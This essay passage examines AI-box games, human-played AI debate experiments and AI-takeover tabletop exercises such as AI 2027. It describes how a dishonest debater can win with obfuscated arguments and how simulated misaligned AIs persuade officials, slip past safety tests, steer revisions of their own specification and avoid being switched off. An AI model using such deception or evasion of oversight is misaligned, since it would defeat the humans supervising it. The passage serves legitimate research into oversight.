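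The gatekeepers' opinions after the games also need some discounting. Alexei and the anonymous player had just beaten Tuxedage, yet they put his chances against an average person at 80% and 90%, well above his actual record. They may be right, since his opponents were mostly determined volunteers rather than average people. But Tuxedage wondered whether they were rationalising a purchase, because people who have paid $300 for an experience like to think it was remarkable.

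### Harm to the players

Several players were distressed after their games. Tuxedage was miserable for days after losing to Alexei, and some of the tactics he had invented disgusted him. pinkgothic was shaking when the game ended, then felt like a fraud for several days for having won. datawitch lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked on the door. SoundLogic enjoyed his game and thought it well worth the $40, but said that one method Tuxedage had kept in reserve would have seriously upset him for a long time. The two talked the game over afterwards for nearly as long as they had played.

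Some readers doubt the players' accounts of distress. One commenter under Tuxedage's last report could not see how text exchanged in an agreed fiction could hurt more than a sad novel, and suspected that the players had made the whole thing up. The players may have exaggerated, but the game differs from a novel in ways that could make it hurt more. The person playing the AI can research their opponent and adjust each message to the last reply, and the opponent may have a reputation for toughness at stake.

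Organisers of such games should therefore assume that either player may be hurt, including the persuader. Tuxedage's policy of not playing against friends, which he bent for Alexei, is sensible, and so is a proper conversation afterwards. Players should also be free to stop at any time. That conflicts with Tuxedage's rules, under which a gatekeeper who leaves early loses. It would also make the results harder to interpret, because the gatekeepers closest to giving in might be the most likely to leave, so organisers would have to report unfinished games separately and not count them as refusals.

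The distress also limits how much evidence anyone can collect. A commenter in 2013 noticed that many people wanted to play the gatekeeper but few were willing to play the AI. Tuxedage kept raising his price to deter challengers, eventually to $3,000 a game and another $3,000 if he won. He played the AI in five of the twelve single games, so the tally largely reflects what one person could do.

### No real danger, but only a human persuader

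Several commenters under datawitch's post objected that datawitch knew typing the words would not unleash a superintelligence. They questioned whether giving in to Ra was any evidence of how datawitch would act if the danger seemed real.

datawitch replied that the game is also much easier for the gatekeeper than the real thing would be. The gatekeeper has to last only two hours, instead of doing it every day as a job. The AI can't copy itself to another computer while nobody is looking, and the person playing it is no superintelligence. datawitch did not claim that these handicaps exactly cancel out the lower stakes, only that wins in spite of them are weak evidence that a superintelligence could do the same.

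Both sides are right about the direction of the effect they describe. Releases should be more common in games than in reality because the danger is imaginary, but the persuader is a human with little time, which should make them less common. The games don't measure how large either effect is.

The release rate in games could be far from the real rate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the AI is released in 5% of games, which is odds of 1 to 19. If real danger cut those odds tenfold and a superhuman persuader with unlimited time raised them a hundredfold, the real rate would be 34%. If the danger cut them a hundredfold and the persuader raised them only tenfold, the real rate would be about 0.5%. Another thousand games would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap between those two results.

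The argument from handicaps is also flawed because it assumes that whatever persuaded the gatekeeper could still persuade someone who was frightened. If datawitch gave in because nothing was really at stake, a cleverer persuader could not count on the same weakness in a real gatekeeper.

But the objection assumes that real keepers would be frightened. One commenter pointed out that employees of the leading AI companies already read text from a new model and decide whether to approve its release, and suspected that these employees overestimate their resistance to being fooled. Someone who has approved a dozen models without incident may feel no more danger than datawitch did, so the difference in stakes might have little effect on their behaviour.

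Players can raise the stakes with money. Yudkowsky won one of the three games he played for thousands of dollars, and Tuxedage lost both games in which his opponents stood to lose another $750. One release in five games fits the objection, but these gatekeepers had also chosen to pay for a hard game, and one of them had rewritten a rule in his own favour. Money is also an awkward substitute for danger, because a gatekeeper who becomes convinced that releasing the AI would be best for the imaginary world still has $750 worth of reasons to refuse, while a real keeper convinced of the same thing would have no such reason.

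Confident gatekeepers have offered to bet much larger sums. One commenter under datawitch's post was willing to stake between $10,000 and $100,000 against a tenth as much, with a mutually acceptable referee, and predicted that nobody would take the bet. Another offered the same odds at $10,000. At those odds, an AI player who won more than one game in eleven would profit on average. We could conclude little from a lack of takers, though, because an AI player who staked $1,000 with a 20% chance of winning would still lose it four times out of five, after a gruelling evening. Both Tuxedage and pinkgothic had also said that they did not want to play the AI again.

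### Gatekeepers' motives and the private logs

Some commenters suspected that the later gatekeepers, too, didn't care much about winning or gave in to publicise AI risk. Many of these gatekeepers would at least have had the motive. Unlike the sceptics Yudkowsky had sought out, Alexei thought before he played that an advanced AI would have a 99% chance of getting past him, and datawitch was already certain that a superintelligence could escape. Tuxedage also donated his winnings to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's AI-risk research organisation. In SoundLogic's game he did this to show that he could not be secretly handing the money back, but it meant that a sympathetic gatekeeper who lost was giving to a cause they supported. There is no sign that anybody gave in for this reason, and Alexei, who had one of the largest donations at stake, held out.

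Publishing a game's log might settle some of these doubts. When pinkgothic published most of one, a reader said they would never have done what Tarwedge did, a reaction Yudkowsky had predicted. The same reader still found the log very convincing about what other people would do. Another reader could still hardly believe the outcome but accepted that the game was genuine, which they had not accepted about games with unpublished logs.

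datawitch did not want to publish. The conversation included things that datawitch would not want on a public forum, and would probably have gone differently if the players had expected an audience. As a compromise, a commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether the AI player had offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper had given in to spread the word about AI safety.

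Tuxedage had already tried a version of this in 2013. MixedNuts read the log of the SoundLogic game, Alexei read the log of the anonymous one, and both confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. These checks give some assurance, but both readers had previously played against Tuxedage, and a gatekeeper could give in for publicity without breaking any rule. The reviewer of pinkgothic's game looked at it more broadly and found a weakness in the agreed backstory that neither player had noticed.

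Even a careful reader can't see a motive that the gatekeeper never typed, and reading the logs of reported games doesn't correct for refusals that go unreported. To correct for those, players would have to announce each game in advance, as Yudkowsky advised. They would also have to name the reader and commit to publishing the reader's answers whatever the outcome. datawitch did part of this by telling a few friends about the game and agreeing with Ra to write about it afterwards.

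## People standing in for AI debaters before human judges

Nobody can tell from an AI-box game whether the gatekeeper made a mistake, because the AI is fictional and no fact settles whether it deserved to be released. Outsiders also seldom see the argument that worked. Role-played debates avoid both problems. People still speak for AI systems, but they argue about questions with known answers, and a human judge has to pick the right answer.

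The idea comes from debate, a proposed method for training AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue over the answer to a question while a human picks the winner, with training rewarding the systems for winning. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, honesty should become the winning strategy, and people could then supervise systems that know more than they do.

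Whether debate works depends partly on the judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and flaws. A strong judge could follow arguments they would never have thought of, while a biased judge would reward debaters for exploiting the bias. They guessed that a threshold of ability separated the two outcomes, but did not know whether people were above it. Language models could not yet hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI debaters as well as the judge.

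### How a debate game works

The organiser picks a question with a known answer and a plausible wrong one. In Irving and Askell's simplest version, the question was whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, could see the photograph, but the judge could not. They argued by drawing rectangles and describing what was inside them. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that could not be a lie. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle it.

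Because the correct answer is known, a judge who sides with the liar has made an error, even if the decision felt reasonable. AI-box tallies, by contrast, don't distinguish between releases caused by a gatekeeper's lapse and those that were a sensible response to invented evidence.

A judge who ignores both debaters will be right half the time, which gives the organiser a baseline, whereas a gatekeeper who ignores the AI wins every game. Unlike a gatekeeper, the judge also has help from a debater who knows as much as the liar and wants to expose them.

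Organisers can show a transcript of the debate to new judges, who do not know who lied and have to commit to an answer, whereas readers of an AI-box log would know how the conversation ended. Irving and Askell tried this with a debate about quantum computers, and every judge identified the honest debater.

In an earlier debate, also about theoretical computer science, the lay judge chose the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding because the judge hardly spoke. In the quantum debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

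Human players can also be caught lying in ways that an AI might not be. A judge in the photograph game could ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would struggle to invent them fast enough. Irving and Askell worried most that a method could work with human debaters but fail with AI, because experts have usually practised only telling the truth about their subject. As in the AI-box game, the persuader's successes are therefore more informative than the failures.

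### Arguments too long to check

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI started looking for ways a dishonest debater could win. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. When a debate failed, they looked for the cause, changed the rules and played again, rather than trying to estimate a success rate precisely.

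At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the truth. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from weak points. So the team had each debater split their argument into a few short claims. The opponent objected to one of them, and the next round dealt only with that objection. After enough rounds, the dispute should be small enough for the judge to settle.

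Liars then exploited ambiguity. In the ice puzzle, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and the liar used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. To counter this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who does not know how the argument has developed since. Because people can't be copied, human players had to approximate this by going back and replaying the debate when an answer surprised them.

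All of this assumes that the honest debater knows which claim to attack. A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest player could often prevent this with what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which nearly every step is true and neither side knows where the few false ones are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so there must be an error, but cannot point to it.

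They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without knowing what they are. A liar who denies that it has any can pick a dividing point and claim that there are no factors below it and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater could reliably tell which one only if they could factor the number. The liar can then divide the range again.

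Suppose such an argument breaks down into 128 small steps, one of them false, and each round of the debate discards half of the remaining steps. If the honest debater can only guess which half contains the false step, they will reach it after seven rounds in an average of one debate out of 128, and the judge will examine a sound step in the other 127.

The judge cannot distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. If an honest argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, there is only a 37% chance that they all are. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments and found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to rule correctly. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

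The researchers admit that the RSA example would not fool a good judge, because the honest debater could explain why the factors are so hard to find. They saw no comparable way to expose a dishonest argument in physics. As far as they could tell, a liar could construct this kind of argument for every puzzle they had been studying.

The trick requires only that neither debater can search the whole argument for errors and that the judge can't check every step. Both could easily be true of AI systems, so the use of human players matters much less here. It would be a serious problem for an estimate of how often judges go wrong. Making both debaters cleverer does not obviously help, because the liar can write a longer argument.

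Theorists already knew that debate could fail when the best moves were too hard to compute. The games showed that a person could create such a situation on purpose, in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano published examples of the arguments, so sceptics can look for the errors.

The games don't show how often the trick would work. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Some of the errors may be easier to spot than the players believed, and the trick may work unusually well in physics.

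Theorists have nevertheless treated it as a central obstacle. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented work on a new form of debate intended to overcome it. A prover breaks a claim into parts, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The theory assumes that small errors in those probabilities do not change the result much. Models also do not always learn to play as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI agents in both roles, and the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information.

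### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The physics games produced a mechanism but no useful statistics. Researchers at New York University and elsewhere used multiple-choice questions about long stories, mostly science fiction, to measure whether arguments help judges.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers produced 2,944 short arguments, half for right answers and half for wrong ones, and supported them with quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

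Because the writers had not replied to each other, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, those who read the arguments and rebuttals answered correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who had just the story and the quotations. Chance could explain the difference.

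In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found a benefit from debate. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of a university debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story being debated, only the debaters' messages and any short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

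The team compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They also ran both formats with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Format | Sessions | Judge correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
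| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges stated a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right one, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. Before deductions, a judge who was certain and right scored 0, one who called the answers equally likely scored −1, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.3. This rule rewards judges for stating their real confidence, because bluffing lowers their expected score. Judges with one human adviser were right three times in four, but on average they would have scored better by calling the answers equally likely at the outset, because they lost points for extra rounds and lost heavily on confident mistakes.

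The benefit of debate could be small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between 84% and 74% runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The team introduced the single-adviser format only in June, four months after the debates began, and the mix of debaters changed during the study. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

Dishonest human advisers working alone deceived the judge 40% of the time. Every debate also included a liar, but the judge was wrong in only 16% of debates. An AI-box gatekeeper is in much the same position as a judge with a single dishonest adviser, so a second expert with access to the same facts might help a real gatekeeper more than a firmer resolve to refuse.

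The results are compatible with the earlier ones because the studies asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who can look at the story themselves, and a quick skim may have helped them more than two partisan summaries. Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps people who must rely on experts. They also let judges ask questions and prolong the debate, so a debater who lied always risked another challenge. Any of these differences, or the debaters' skill, might explain the benefit. The second set-up is closer to supervising an AI that knows more than its overseer.

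It is harder to explain why free-form debate worked here after failing in physics. Verified quotations probably helped, since a liar can't easily redefine a passage that the judge can read. Michael and colleagues also did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem, perhaps because a few lines of a story often settle the question. The standard of success was different too, since 84% accuracy would have missed the OpenAI team's target.

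Because they had known answers and full transcripts, the researchers could also examine the judges' mistakes. In 46% of mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind. A compulsory extra round would prevent such early stopping. SoundLogic's regrets about releasing Tuxedage's AI suggest that a similar delay could help, but they are one player's recollection of one game. Judges of human debates were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

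These games can only test judges on questions with known answers, and whether a particular AI is safe to release is not one of them. The judge also risks only a leaderboard ranking, and no adviser spends hours trying to change what the judge wants. The experiments measure how well judges resist being deceived about facts, which is only part of what a gatekeeper needs.

### When models took over the debating

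GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a skilled human liar. Judges were correct more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), and a debate between two copies gave no detectable advantage over a single adviser. Michael and colleagues predicted that debate would become more useful as models learned to argue and deceive.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) provided early support for debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models to win debates about a long text, and the judges, which were also language models, became more accurate. The judges did not improve when a lone adviser was trained to be persuasive.

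By 2026, researchers could put AI debaters before human judges instead of using people as stand-ins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges in the earlier experiments were unlikely to start with mistaken beliefs, because they were asked about stories they had not read.

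Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate agrees with the 2023 result for human debaters and contradicts the null result for GPT-4, at least for this kind of question. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the judges who read debates started lower than the others, so they had more room to improve. Groups did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when their votes were weighted.

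Debate helped less consistently when models were the judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beat a single adviser only when the machine judge was above a certain level of capability. This resembles the threshold Irving and Askell had guessed at for human judges, which nobody has located.

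Training tests a judge harder than a single debate does, because the models can keep adjusting until they find whatever wins. In 2026 Google DeepMind's alignment team reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model trained alone to score well with an AI judge on mathematics problems kept earning higher marks after its accuracy had begun to fall. Training with debate reduced the problem but did not always remove it. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit a weak judge.

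According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. They found that debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given gap in skill, but that the overseer's chances fell in all four games as the other side grew stronger. Human role-play could not have measured that decline because the debaters had only a temporary advantage over the judge from having read the story.

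## Tabletop exercises in which a person plays the AI

Unlike those debaters, a person who plays a superintelligence in a tabletop exercise has no real advantage over the other players, so the rules have to give them one.

The best-known exercise of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems do more and more of the AI research and surpass humans by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity, and players in the exercise can look for others. The group reports on the AI 2027 website that it has run the exercise more than 30 times. Participants have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies.

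### How a session runs

About a dozen people take part in the AI 2027 tabletop exercise. The roles include the US President, the Chinese government, the leading AI company, its safety team, and the press and public. One person plays the AI, or several AIs at once. In the original version, the scenario begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a session in Montréal, describes a later version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee.

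Each round takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. Players negotiate with one another and announce what their characters do. The facilitator, whom the organisers call "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. The Montréal session was to last three or four hours.

A roll of the dice, or a draw from a range of possible goals, determines whether the AI shares human values, has conflicting ones, or has a mixture of the two, so the player does not choose what the AI wants. The AI's abilities grow on a schedule that the organisers take from their own forecast.

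### Playing a mind cleverer than one's own

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes an afternoon spent playing the AI. A dice roll gave him an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. The AI became more capable every round, including at training even stronger AI systems, while Adler's own abilities stayed the same. "I'm not actually a superintelligence," he writes, and he thought a real one would probably have come up with better plans than his.

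The AI's plan can be only as clever as the person playing the AI, which makes it weaker than it should be. But the rules can also make the AI stronger than anyone has shown it would be. In the AI-box game, the person playing the AI had to persuade the other player. In a tabletop exercise, the player can announce that the AI has won over a minister, and the facilitator may rule that it succeeded because it is so capable by now. Each step of the plan can therefore succeed through abilities the player does not have.

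Some game designers have looked for ways to give the AI a real advantage. One response to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's essay on simulations for large groups, suggested that an online audience could play the AI together and out-think the people in the room. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* proposes modifying the strategy video game StarCraft so that a player could build a supercomputer that summons a stranger from a higher skill level. The stranger may secretly be on the summoner's side or may win only if everyone else loses. The summoner could watch the stranger closely, lend them troops and threaten to destroy the supercomputer if the stranger rebelled.

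If the newcomer took over, nobody could attribute it to a facilitator's generosity, because the newcomer would be the better player. The game would test whether weaker players can control a stronger one who is also useful to them. We would learn less about persuasion, since someone can be excellent at StarCraft without being persuasive.

### Two games with opposite endings

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two variants of the AI Futures exercise. In one, the scenario made the US government more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected in reality. The US led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, it considered American dominance of AI as unacceptable as human extinction, and the AIs won easily.

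Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the United States can go back to winning the race and accept some risk that AI takes over. China therefore has good reason to take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in the first game, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to side with it against the United States. When China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government that is ahead and unconcerned. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly in the second game, although that game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

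The humans' victory in the first game is not very surprising, because the scenario gave the most powerful country a competent government that wanted to pause. China's failure is more interesting because the rules did not require it, and anyone who understands bargaining can assess Kwa's explanation without trusting the game. But each scenario was played only once, and the result could also have depended on the AI's goals, which are drawn at random. An AI with kinder goals might have spared the humans in the second game however badly China bargained.

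Much the same happened in an earlier session, described in *AI #92* (2024) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz played the head of OpenAI at a conference in November 2024. The game ended well, but only because a die roll had given the AIs something close to true morality. Mowshowitz thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in such a scenario and would have won. The players had agreed on a pause, but it was too loose to work.

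If the players always end up trusting the AI, humanity succeeds only when the dice make the AI benevolent, so its success rate depends on the odds the organisers chose. If they set that chance at one in three, humanity will do well in about a third of games. That figure is not evidence of how likely a real AI is to be benevolent.

### Persuasion that the rules supply

Kwa's most striking lesson is that AIs can in effect take over the world by persuasion early in the game, when they are very persuasive but not yet superhuman. By then everyone of strategic importance needs AI advisers, and the AIs use every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. But Kwa cautions that real AIs may be less persuasive than the ones in these exercises.

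A facilitator's beliefs can determine the result of an exercise. Suppose the facilitator believes that an AI at a certain level of ability can win over senior officials, and the schedule has the AI reach that level in the sixth month. The AI player tries to win them over that month, and the facilitator rules that it works. The players have added only the decision to try, so someone who concludes from the exercise that AI could take over by persuasion within six months is just repeating the facilitator's belief and the organisers' schedule.

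It would be different if the AI player had talked another player into something, because one person would then have changed another's mind with words, as in the AI-box game. We could at least ask whether the same words would work outside the game. Both kinds of persuasion can occur in the same session, and Kwa does not say how much of each there was. Such accounts would be much more useful if they recorded the two separately.

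Some designers openly give the AI an advantage. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests improvements to The Endgame, a game for about 40 players that the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley. It proposes that the AI players gain new powers as companies release better models, perhaps including the power to persuade humans to take actions. By "Tier 6 or whatever", the AI would be virtually unstoppable unless the whole world united against it. The essay's reason is that an even contest would be boring and a poor analogy for reality. This may be a good way to teach people what a sudden loss of control would be like, but the AI's victories should not count as evidence that such a loss is likely.

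The organisers have to choose how persuasive the AI is, and people who know the subject well disagree about the right level. At the same conference, Mowshowitz argued with people who thought humans were already close to the limit of persuasiveness. He found this absurd, since an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders and also have unlimited time to think and to practise on simulated listeners. He admits that his arguments "proved, ironically, highly unpersuasive". A reader of *AI #92* quoted an older exchange in which one blogger doubted that an AI could outdo history's most successful cult leaders, and another replied that the coldest day in Athens would have been a bad guide to absolute zero.

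The argument that AI can exceed the human record is a fair reply to anyone who treats that record as a ceiling. But a facilitator needs to know when AI will pass it and by how much, and the argument doesn't provide a date. Trials with real models can measure some of this. Mowshowitz noticed that the date had a big effect on how the games went, and one reader liked the idea of rolling dice to set it.

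A better approach would be for the organisers to run the same scenario with persuasive AI arriving early, late or never, and see whether the AIs still win. They would need about 23 games of each version, or 69 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the AIs' win rate from 80% to 40% at the usual 5% significance threshold. With a dozen players and three and a half hours a session, that would take about 2,900 hours of people's time. The results would show how much the assumption about when persuasive AI arrives matters in the game, but the organisers would need other evidence to find out whether it is true.

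Repeating a game without changing its assumptions helps less. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in September 2025. All its runs started from a scenario of rapid AI progress and geopolitical tension, and all ended with the United States and China close to a major war. Because they shared a starting point, the runs were not independent evidence of a risk of war, though one participant found it striking that two had ended alike. In the September game, employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until the announcement that American companies had developed AI as capable as people, which predictably made the strikers replaceable.

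The forecast and the exercise are not independent either. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, and players in its exercises now start from that scenario and follow its schedule. The organisers say most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Since the game's AI improves on schedule unless somebody stops it, this result is to be expected and should not make anyone more confident in the forecast.

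### Advisers on every side

Players can still learn something that doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is. After playing, Mowshowitz thought that everyone would delegate to the AIs, which would need no manipulation beyond appearing helpful and aligned. The players feared that if they refused the help, their rivals would accept it and win. He had expected some pressure to delegate, but it was stronger than he had realised.

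The reasoning also holds outside the game. If an AI adviser gives a government an edge over a rival without one, each government has reason to use one, either to gain that edge or to avoid falling behind. Both therefore use advisers, even if each would prefer that neither did. A misaligned adviser can then influence both governments without having had to persuade either to give it access. An agreement could prevent this, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

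This route is more worrying than the one in the AI-box game, because the gatekeeper in that game loses nothing by refusing. But it assumes that the AI's advice is worth having and that the rivals believe they are in a race. The players also had to guess what a company or government would do, and people at an AI conference may guess badly. An organisation can still test the lesson on itself by asking what it would do if it began to distrust an AI system that its competitors were still using.

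Kwa describes another gap. An AI with goals of its own could pursue them without ever disobeying its specification, the document in which developers set out how it should behave. It would seem safe because it follows the specification faithfully and accepts correction. But if it also advises the people who revise the specification, its advice can gradually change the rules to permit what it wanted. Kwa suggests that developers take particular care to prevent AI systems from exerting undue influence on their users.

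This risk is worth taking seriously even without superhuman persuasion, since ordinary advice might be enough over several revisions of the AI's rules. A fairly clear remedy is that somebody who doesn't rely on the AI's advice should review those revisions, though such a person could be hard to find in a company where everybody uses it.

The safety tests in Kwa's second game failed for a similar reason. The AI wanted power but had some ethical limits, and the American companies tested mainly for outrageous acts that those limits already ruled out, so the tests missed its misalignment. The AI player had found a weakness in this type of test, and developers can check their own tests for it.

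Players sometimes do things that the usual story of AI takeover leaves out. In one tabletop exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, but they declined to build a superintelligence because they did not think they could control it, the same problem humans had with them. We don't know whether real AIs would be as cautious, but the exercise gives forecasters a reason to defend the assumption that a misaligned AI will always want a stronger successor, if they rely on it.

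### Quick rulings by the facilitator

Players can try almost anything, so the facilitator often has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected move would work. A commenter under *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise found this frustrating. They wanted to trust that the simulated world was responding accurately to creative strategies, but it was limited by the facilitator's "time to make quick ad-hoc calls". They also thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures exercise.

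According to the essay, the problem with The Endgame was that players had no budget. A company could announce a new model, and China could announce a cyberattack, with no explicit limit on how much either could do in a turn. The essay proposes giving players limited computing power, talent, capital, infrastructure and manufacturing capacity, which their actions would use up. Because players can count resources such as chips, the facilitator would have many fewer decisions to make. The facilitator would probably still have to decide whether persuasion works, since nobody knows how much it takes to change a president's mind.

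The AI Futures Project leaves some of these decisions to dice, so the facilitator can't simply choose the outcome, though somebody still has to choose the odds. The group has also planned an online version, which it hopes millions of people will eventually play. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* suggests that language models could play the other characters, so the game wouldn't need a facilitator. A model would have more time for each ruling than a busy human, but it might then be deciding how easily an AI can persuade people, and its judgement on that needs checking too.

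Another objection was that the game simplified too much. A commenter on Kwa's account expected the real world to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because the same model pursues different goals under different instructions. Someone who appeared to be an organiser replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In Kwa's second game, OpenAI's AIs made up 20% of all AIs at first and more than half at one point, and the five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Treating the rest as minor characters was therefore a reasonable approximation. That answers the objection if real computing power is as concentrated as it was in the game. Another reply conceded that the exercise could capture only limited detail, since nobody can list millions of goals.

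Outsiders could judge these exercises better if they could read the rules. One would-be developer of the online version complained that the *AI 2027* website contained "precious little mechanical information". Sentient Futures has published the materials for its adaptation, so other groups can change an assumption and play again. A log of the facilitator's rulings would help even more, because readers could see which of the AI's successes came from another player's decision and which from a dice roll.

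### The Treacherous Turn

In the role-playing game The Treacherous Turn, the players jointly control a misaligned AI in the modern world, and the game master plays the humans who try to stop it. Kokotajlo (2023) announced the game in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*. It began as a project he mentored at AI Safety Camp. In the introductory scenario, the AI was built to play games, and its new game awards points for expressions of human happiness.

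*Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* had sketched such a game earlier, with some ingenious rules to help ordinary people play a superior mind. Players could stop the clock and talk for as long as they liked, because the AI thinks faster than humans. Each time the AI improved itself, they would earn the right to undo a move, as if it had foreseen the consequences. If copies of the AI lost contact with each other, the players would split into separate rooms.

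These rules improve the players' plans as well as their chances of success. A group that can deliberate for an hour over one moment of the story, and take back its mistakes, will play better than one person with a few minutes to think. But the game master still decides whether a human character believes what the AI tells them.

The makers put enjoyment first because they thought the game would be useless if it wasn't fun. A commenter on the early sketch doubted that a truly superhuman opponent could be fun, since the players would lose, but another replied that a game needs the possibility of losing. The Treacherous Turn avoids this problem by putting the players on the stronger side. Its game master also has good reason to keep the contest close, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from how often the AI wins. The sketch's author hoped that such games would end the belief that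 people can always just switch an AI off. Players who spend an evening looking for ways an AI could avoid being switched off may well find some that people with this belief had missed, and those can be checked afterwards.

### Whether players change their minds

The organisers of the AI Futures exercise say that it has helped their own thinking and that reviews have been positive, and the title of Adler's piece describes a change of mind. After the Sentient Futures game, one participant said they believed more strongly that time to influence the future for animals was running out. Another said the game had made them sad.

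These are recollections from people who had just spent an afternoon on the exercise, and none comes with a record of what the person believed beforehand. The organisers could easily collect one by asking players before the session how likely a government would be to keep using an AI adviser it distrusted, then asking again afterwards and a few months later. A comparison group could spend the same time reading *AI 2027*, which would show whether playing has any effect beyond that of reading the story.

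Questions about how the exercise changed players' minds would need some care, because a player who leaves more afraid of AI persuasion may have learned that fear from a facilitator who kept ruling that persuasion worked. A large change of mind would then be a reason for concern about the exercise. If players become more worried about delegation, they have at least felt the pressure to delegate. Sentient Futures warns that its own game was only as good as the participants' ability to see things from their characters' perspectives, so it would also be worth asking people who hold the characters' jobs the same questions.

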